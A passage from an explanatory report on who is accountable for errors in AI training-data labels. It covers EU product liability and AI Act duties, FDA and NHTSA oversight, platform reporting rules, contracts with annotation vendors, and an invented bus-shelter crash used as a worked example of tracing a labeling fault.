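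The Act also affects suppliers, though only through their customers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. The original Act already included this duty, as the ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, pointed out. The amendments made breaches of it punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

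Annotation is probably one of these services, although the Act does not name it here. If so, a medical software company would need a written agreement that gives it the instructions its annotation vendor used and the results of the vendor's checks. The Act does not prescribe in detail what the agreement must contain. People who release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and the exemption may cover the makers of some public datasets.

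### Liability for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation rather than how companies should build products, will apply sooner than the data rules. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the old directive continues to apply to earlier products, so two identical cars could fall under different rules for years.

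Some countries will be late in adopting the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country has written it into national law. An Austrian injured by a new product might therefore have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

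The directive adopted by the European Parliament and Council treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

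Compensation under this directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A Facebook user who loses a post because of a wrong label has no claim. A patient whom a biased program passed over would need to show that this harmed their health.

The directive makes claims about AI easier to prove in two ways. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product is defective if the defendant refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

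When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This is much easier to meet than the retraining test an engineer would want, so a court can order compensation without anyone finding out whether the labels were wrong. If a car drives into a clearly visible man, his lawyer may be able to establish a defect from the crash alone, without discussing annotation.

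The disclosure rule may also fail when records are missing or held by someone else. It covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A carmaker could truthfully answer that only its vendor has the labeling instructions, or that nobody kept them. The directive does presume a defect when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, but such logs cover how the product operated, not how annotators labeled its training data.

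From 2028, if a medical device company breaches Article 10 of the AI Act, a court might presume that its device is defective. The claimant would first have to persuade the court that Article 10, a rule about datasets, is a product safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). A year later, EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

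### Could an injured person sue the annotation vendor?

Suppose the crash at the glass bus shelter happens in 2029, in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and involves a new car. The injured man can sue the carmaker. If another company supplied the perception software, he can probably sue that company too, because the law treats software as a product and the supplier made a component of the car. He can claim the full amount from either company, and no contract between them can limit what he receives.

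The annotation vendor is harder to hold liable. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable and defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product. The man's lawyer could argue that labels are intangible items that were integrated into the car through the trained model.

The vendor has the better arguments under the directive, at least for training labels. The preamble excludes information, digital files and services as such, apart from files that control manufacturing. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads it the same way in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), which concludes that data not classed as software is generally not a product. The labels are also not in the car. They changed the model's weights during training, and the carmaker could delete them without affecting how the car drives. All of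 this is interpretation, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

A company that supplies live map data would be more exposed to liability than a vendor that labels training images. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. A map service that supplies a driverless car with the location of road edges looks similar. If a supplier's annotator left out a road edge and the car hit someone, the supplier might be liable alongside the carmaker. A vendor that made the same omission in a training image would probably not be liable under the directive.

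Even if a court treated training labels as a component, the vendor would have a defence in the bus shelter case. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. The vendor could show the court the carmaker's rule to "ignore any figure in glass". It would not have this defence if the carmaker had told annotators to label people in shelters and they had skipped them. A vendor therefore has good reason to keep every version of the instructions it receives.

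The man could also sue the vendor for negligence under national law, but he would normally have to prove carelessness and causation without the directive's presumptions. He has little reason to, since the carmaker is easier to sue and probably richer. If the carmaker pays him, it may then try to recover the money from the vendor. If the vendor is not liable under the directive, the carmaker's claim will depend on their contract and on national law.

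### What the FDA asks of medical AI

In the US, the FDA's published expectations about annotators are more specific than the AI Act's, but they are not binding. The main text is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025 that recommends what companies should include when they apply to market a device with AI functions.

The draft recommends that a company explain how it established the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If the standard is based on clinicians' judgments, the company should describe their protocol, how much their answers varied and how it settled disagreements. For data annotation, the draft recommends describing the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, and the checks on their consistency. An accurate description of how the Chinese eye-screening images were labeled would have shown that only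 one grader had seen most of the images labeled as not needing referral.

A company can depart from guidance without breaking the law. But it still has to convince the FDA that its device is safe and effective enough to market, and the agency can ask for more information before deciding. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter in a handbook for regulatory specialists, says the FDA often requests that at least half of the test data come from the US, although no rule or guidance explicitly requires it. The chapter also calls a robust reference standard a key step in developing software that helps doctors detect disease.

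The 2025 draft has no known final version. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an international draft from April 2026, does not bind companies either. It builds on earlier principles for medical AI that emphasize data quality.

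Binding rules include the "special controls" that the FDA sets for a type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new orders that set such controls. One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, and its controls address risks such as false positives and algorithm failures. A company that must show how often its software raises false alarms needs test labels to check the software's output against, so controls like these can indirectly affect label quality.

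The FDA's quality management rules are also binding. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires device makers to control their suppliers and any work they outsource. This arguably covers a vendor that annotates data for a cancer detection program. But the rules apply to the device maker, so if a vendor were poorly supervised, the FDA would normally raise the problem with the maker.

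### How recall law reaches a labeling fault

US vehicle law has no specific duty on labels, but it can still require a recall if bad labels lead to a safety defect. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. It must notify the agency within five working days of determining that the defect exists. The Act's definition of a defect includes defects in "performance", and NHTSA confirmed in a 2016 enforcement bulletin that its authority extends to automated driving technology and software.

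NHTSA also doesn't have to find the cause of the failures. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect from a record of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering fault. So if a car's software keeps missing people in bus shelters, NHTSA could seek a recall whether the cause was a labelling instruction, a camera or the braking software.

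The law can therefore be effective against dangerous cars while producing little information about labels. A manufacturer can fix a car's behavior with a software update and describe the defect as a failure to detect pedestrians. Waymo's recall over the Phoenix pole included map corrections, but the company did not report how the map came to be wrong. The Act does not require an annotation vendor to report anything unless the vendor also makes vehicles or vehicle equipment.

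Under recall law, regulators also act late. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, none of which covers training data. NHTSA does not approve a car's software before sale, so it has no reason to examine the labels until drivers complain or people get hurt.

### What platforms must report

In content moderation, the EU requires large platforms to publish less detailed versions of figures that Meta declined to give the Oversight Board. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online services other than small ones must report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include the number of complaints about moderation decisions and how often the company reversed a decision. If the service uses automated tools, the report must also include indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error.

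Article 42 adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. They must also state how many people moderate content in each language and describe the moderators' qualifications, language expertise and training. Moderators' decisions often become training labels, so this is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring public information about annotators. The requirement probably doesn't cover people who label training data but don't moderate live posts.

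The breakdown by language would not have exposed the problems that BSR described at Meta, because Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages. Amharic is not one either. The Act also doesn't require separate figures for dialects, so the total for English could hide a tool's errors on African American English.

An error rate also depends on how the platform finds its errors, and the Act itself doesn't specify a method. Suppose a bad entry in a matching bank removes 10,000 copies of a harmless cartoon, 215 users appeal and 210 succeed. A platform that counts only reversed decisions would report an error rate of 2.1%, although all 10,000 removals were wrong. Having independent reviewers relabel a random sample would give a far better estimate. The European Commission has introduced standard templates that should make these reports easier to compare, but the reported error rates will still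 be unreliable if platforms check their decisions against a weak reference standard.

The largest platforms must also assess the risks from their services, including their moderation systems, and pay for independent audits. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make these assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems built into those platforms. An auditor could ask to see training labels, although the Digital Services Act does not specifically require it.

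### Technical standards

Standards can turn a phrase such as "free of errors" into procedures that a company can follow. Following them is normally voluntary, but the EU gives some standards legal weight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. Delays to these standards are one reason for the Act's new dates.

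ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it have to specify, build, check and maintain a dataset, starting from what the car must do safely. They should ask which label errors could lead to a crash and choose their checks accordingly. It complements ISO 21448, an older standard on the "functional insufficiencies" that Koopman looked for in the Cruise crash.

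The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Its parts define terms, provide quality measures, set requirements for managing data quality and describe processes, including how to organize labelling. A carmaker could use it to measure the share of bounding boxes labelled with the wrong class, but would have to decide for itself what share is acceptable.

None of these laws, guidance documents or standards is known to set a general numerical limit on label error. Companies set the accuracy targets that annotators work to, such as the 95% that one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described. A carmaker and its vendor can agree on a stricter error limit for pedestrians than for parked vans, or on a single average for everything, without needing a regulator's approval.

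## What would accountability for label quality look like?

Error limits are left largely to contracts. A fair way to divide responsibility between a developer and its annotation vendor is to ask which of them could have prevented each kind of fault.

### Who controls what

The developer decides what the model is for and usually sets the schema, the instructions, the price, the deadline and the test each batch must pass. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of two annotation companies, found that in every project observed, annotators worked to the client's requirements and generally took their doubts to their superiors.

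Clients don't always know exactly what they need. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at three vehicle makers, a supplier and an annotation company in Sweden for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. One said customers usually sent very abstract requirements, such as "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Others could not say how to measure label quality, which makes it hard to write a quality target into a contract.

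The vendor recruits and trains the annotators, divides up the work and reviews it. It may also change the rules. An expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that its staff frequently revised clients' guidelines to make the work more efficient. Annotators have the least control. They apply the rules to one image after another, and can report a doubt only if the company gives them a way to.

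| Fault | Who should answer for it first | What would shift responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Random label error | The vendor | The developer set a price or time limit that made careful work impossible |
| Systematic label error | The vendor, if the instructions were clear | The developer's instructions did not cover the case |
| Schema fault | The developer | The vendor knew about the gap and did not report it |
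| Instruction fault | The developer | The vendor changed the rule or held back annotators' objections |

This table covers how the two companies should divide responsibility between themselves. The developer should compensate an injured person for all four kinds of fault, because it chose to release the model and could have tested it on people in bus shelters. It can then try to recover the money from the vendor if the vendor broke the contract.

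Annotators are not in the table because everyone who labels thousands of images makes some mistakes, and the vendor's review is supposed to catch them. Deliberate spam is different, but the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed errors on tiredness and mental shortcuts, not cheating.

There is a case for making vendors carry more of the liability. A vendor that labels street scenes for ten carmakers may know better than any of them which road users their schemas leave out. The choice of vendor also affects label quality. Rädsch and colleagues found that, even with spam excluded, the share of images without severe errors was more than twice as high at every annotation company as on Mechanical Turk, where they had admitted only crowdworkers with a 98% approval rate on more than 5,000 tasks. And a vendor that isn't liable for bad labels can win contracts by skimping on quality.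 Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, writes from the perspective of a buyer, the software company Adobe, and calls this a "race to the bottom".

These are good reasons to hold vendors liable for poor review and for concealing known problems, but weaker reasons to hold them liable for a rule the developer wrote. A vendor may not know what the labels are for, and if it had to pay for crashes caused by the rule about glass, the carmaker would have less reason to get the rule right.

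### Do bad working conditions cause bad labels?

The strongest evidence concerns instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group received detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. A second received an incomplete version, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Some people in each group could also earn a bonus worth two thirds of their basic pay if they got at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers right.

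Accuracy was 85.6% with the detailed rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference to accuracy, which was 80.1% for annotators who could earn it and 78.2% for the others. It also slowed people down more, adding 27% to the time per image, while the detailed rules added 15% compared with the general standard.

Part of the advantage of detailed rules comes from how the test was graded. A researcher had decided the correct answers by applying those same rules, so the other two groups were graded on a definition they had not seen. Someone who thought a ramp without a handrail was usable would lose a point. The experiment therefore shows that clear rules get annotators to give the answers a customer wants. If the handrail rule had been a mistake, the group with detailed rules would have repeated it most often and still scored highest.

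Bonuses had no consistent effect in a larger experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Annotators will probably also report fewer doubts if they have to fill in a form for each one.

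Beck and colleagues also cite research in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels, so the case for decent pay rests more on fairness than on measured accuracy. But short experiments can't capture every effect of low pay. People in the car industry told Saeeda and colleagues that low pay kept experts away, and that high turnover forced companies to keep training new annotators.

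Time limits seem to do most harm on difficult images. One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that a task with no time limit would produce more detailed labels than one with a one-minute limit. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) reanalysed people's answers about small photographs, counting any answer given after a hypothetical time limit as wrong. Extra seconds helped less and less overall, but short limits were worst for images whose subject was small or far away. In street scenes, those would include images of distant pedestrians.

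Fast work isn't necessarily careless. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. The study measured agreement, not correctness, and the annotators chose their own pace. People who speed up with practice may do better than people who have to meet a quota.

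Surveys suggest that many annotators work under pressure, but they don't measure the quality of the labels. Half of the 298 professional annotators surveyed by Rädsch and colleagues named trouble concentrating as a cause of problems in their work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, who earned a median of $15 an hour. Of these, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with a time estimate said it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is a union that campaigns for better conditions, and many of the survey's respondents may have done work unrelated to cars or medicine.

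Some vendors describe the same problem. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, write that companies reward annotators for speed and volume, so annotators are more likely to skip an unclear image than to ask about it. They attribute this to management decisions. Klawa works for an annotation vendor, which has an interest in selling more careful labeling, but people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed also said that annotators skipped unusual cases to meet quotas. Skipping matters more than ordinary carelessness because it repeatedly removes the same kind of image, so pressure to work quickly leads to systematic label errors.

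### Contracts that pay for doubts

Greene proposes a scorecard for buyers to compare vendors in 15 areas. A vendor gets the top grade for handling questions if annotators can ask them inside the labeling tool and are paid for the time. Unrealistic quotas count as poor, and changing the instructions without the client's agreement counts as unacceptable. The scorecard would also help an engineering team explain to its purchasing department why it did not choose the lowest bid.

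Paying per image discourages careful labeling. If most images take ten seconds, an annotator who spends a minute on a half-hidden pedestrian earns a sixth of what a minute usually pays. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes, and higher pay for difficult items.

Paying annotators for each doubt they report would give them a reason to invent doubts. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) asked crowdworkers to find examples that a set of instructions did not settle. When they worked together, 93% of their examples were correct, compared with 60% when they worked alone, but only 33% were useful for improving the instructions. It is safer to pay for the time spent asking and have someone sort the questions. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends answering in writing,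 so that all annotators get the same guidance and the company knows when they got it.

That guide advises against encouraging annotators to ask questions when a task calls for personal judgment, because the answers would push them toward one view. If a platform asks whether a reclaimed slur is offensive, it should keep each annotator's answer and record who chose the final label and why. Annotators can still report that a post is unreadable or that none of the labels fits. Their contracts should not allow pay cuts for giving a minority answer to such a question.

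The contract should also set error limits by severity, in line with the matrix suggested to Saeeda and colleagues. If it allowed annotators to miss no more than 0.1% of pedestrians within braking distance, confirming this would take 3,000 checks, or 50 hours at a minute each. That is a real expense but a small one for a car company, and skimping can be more expensive. One research engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that days saved on annotation had led to "months in model debugging".

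The limits have to cover inconsistent classes as well as imprecise boxes. A box that is two pixels too wide is easy to measure, but engineers told Heyn and colleagues that they had more trouble when the same type of object got different classes in different images. The contract should also let annotators mark an object as unclear without penalty. Annotators who must choose between "pedestrian" and nothing may guess, whereas an object marked "unclear" near the car's path can go to a senior reviewer.

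### Audits before release and appeals afterward

According to *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, important clients often hire consultants to evaluate annotation companies independently. But a consultant who only compares labels with the client's requirements would miss a bad requirement. Before release, an auditor should instead check whether the labels suit the system's job, and must be free to reject the client's instructions.

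Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Healthcare*, call for standardized audits of medical AI in India and more public accountability. They found that organizations there saw data quality checks as a burden, and that many people thought audits were mainly about privacy and security. An audit with that focus could approve a hospital's software without anyone checking the labels against the scans.

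An auditor could partly address developers' likely objections about trade secrets by reading the instructions and relabeling a sample on the developer's premises, then publishing only the error rates for each class and a list of what nobody checked. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues about a similar arrangement in the car industry, where a carmaker can normally see a supplier's confidential details only during joint reviews on the supplier's premises. It would help if a regulator or insurer chose the auditor, since one chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

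After release, successful appeals can show which labels to recheck. Meta's "circuit breaker" uses appeals this way for banked images like the Colombian cartoon. A platform could do the same for training labels by using software to find the labels on posts similar to a restored one and send them to people who have not seen the original decision. Hospitals could recheck the labels on similar scans whenever a biopsy contradicts their software's result. These checks would miss errors that nobody appeals or tests, so they can't replace random samples.

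### A record for every image

An investigator can trace a failure to its labels only if somebody kept their history. A head of research at a car supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that his company "couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue". He wanted every batch linked to the version of the rules its annotators had followed.

Several proposals go further and would record who labeled each item and how. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical images, attaches a small file to each annotation. The file can include the annotator's qualifications, the tool, the date, the time spent, whether software helped, and what a reviewer decided. The only required entries are the annotator's name or ID and either the date or the tool. The minimum is deliberately low so that anyone who opens a nearly empty file can see what is missing. *AI Model Passport* (2025), another proposal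 for medical AI, would also record the annotator's years of experience. Greene gives the top grade to vendors that supply the version of the instructions behind each label and the annotator's earlier answers.

If annotators drew no box around a person, there is no label to attach a record to. Records therefore have to cover each image as well as each label, including images in which nobody marked anything.

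Storage is cheap, since a 1,000-character record for each of a million images would take up about a gigabyte. Keeping versions in order costs more. The same head of research said version conflicts had destroyed 15% of his company's 3D annotations.

Annotators have reason to worry that a company could use such records to watch them. Investigators mostly need to know whether the same person made a group of labels, so an ID that only the vendor can match to a name is usually enough. They rarely need keystrokes or the exact time spent on each image, although Greene's top grade includes the time. A contract could also forbid using the records to set pay or discipline anyone, except in cases of deliberate fraud.

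### From a missed pedestrian to a retraining test

Suppose a carmaker kept such records before its car hit the man stepping out of the glass bus shelter. This invented entry describes one of its training images.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image | 0418822, front camera, beside a bus stop |
| Used in | Training set 7, which produced detector 5.2 |
| Instructions | Version 3, including rule 12: "Ignore any figure in glass" |
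| Origin of rule 12 | Carmaker's perception team, 3 March, to stop cars braking for reflections |
| First boxes | Drawn by detector 4.9, including one around a woman inside the shelter |
| Annotator | A-17, vendor's employee, who deleted that box under rule 12 |
| Question | A-17 asked if the rule covers real people behind glass. A team leader answered, "Follow the rule." Nobody told the carmaker. |
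| Reviewer | R-04, approved without changes |

The car's log shows that it was running detector 5.2, which the record links to training set 7. The investigator can't search for missing boxes, so she selects images taken near bus stops. New annotators mark every person in those images without seeing the old labels or rule 12. They find 2,000 people behind glass.

The investigator then groups these people by the version of the instructions used to label their images. Of the 400 people in images labeled under version 2, which had no rule about glass, 20 (5%) had no box. Of the 1,600 in images labeled under version 3, 1,520 (95%) had no box. Annotators missed about 3% of people standing outside the shelters under both versions, so they had not simply become less careful.

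She also compares the annotators and finds that all 40 left out most of the people behind glass under version 3, so it would be wrong to blame A-17, whose ID happens to be on the first image she opened. The carmaker wrote a bad rule, and the vendor failed to pass on a question that could have exposed it. If one annotator had made nearly all the omissions, she would look at that person's training and ask why the reviewer had not noticed.

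So far, the evidence shows a label fault in the data used to train the relevant version of the software. To test whether the fault caused the failure, engineers add the 1,520 missing boxes, change nothing else and train ten new models. They train another ten on the original labels. For a third group of ten, they instead add 1,520 missing boxes for pedestrians elsewhere in the data, to check whether labeling any extra pedestrians would have helped.

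Suppose nine of the ten models trained on the original labels fail to detect the man in the crash recording, as do nine of the ten in the third group, but only one of the ten trained on corrected shelter labels fails. If the correction made no difference, a gap this large between the original and corrected groups would arise by chance about once in 900 tests. Thirty training runs may be too expensive for a large model, but fewer runs would give much weaker evidence. With three models in each group, there would be a one in ten chance of seeing all three fail in one group and none in the other, even if the correction had no effect.

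The engineers should also run the models on other shelters and on real reflections. The test images should be labeled under a corrected rule, because the old ones were labeled under rule 12. If the corrected models brake for reflections, the carmaker still has the problem that rule 12 was meant to solve. It needs a narrower rule that tells annotators to ignore reflections but mark people behind glass.

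Finally, the engineers check whether the car could have stopped. Suppose it was travelling at 50 km/h and the corrected models detect the man from 25 metres away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it doesn't hit him. If they detect him only at 15 metres, the car still hits him, but at about 32 km/h. In that case, the bad labels would have made the crash worse but would not have been its only cause.

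With an end-to-end model, engineers would have to compare how the retrained models brake instead of what they detect. Interviews by Gopinath and colleagues suggest that tracing a fault this way is possible but costly and indirect.

Regulators could make such a test possible by requesting the necessary records after a serious crash, which NHTSA did not do in PE25012. They would need every version of the labeling instructions, the reasons for each change, annotators' questions with the answers, and a sample of training images chosen by place or time instead of by label. A company could submit these confidentially, and the regulator could publish only the rule at fault and the test result. Carmakers have their own reason to collect this evidence. One told Heyn and colleagues that a company that has to prove due diligence can't just believe a supplier who says the system will work.
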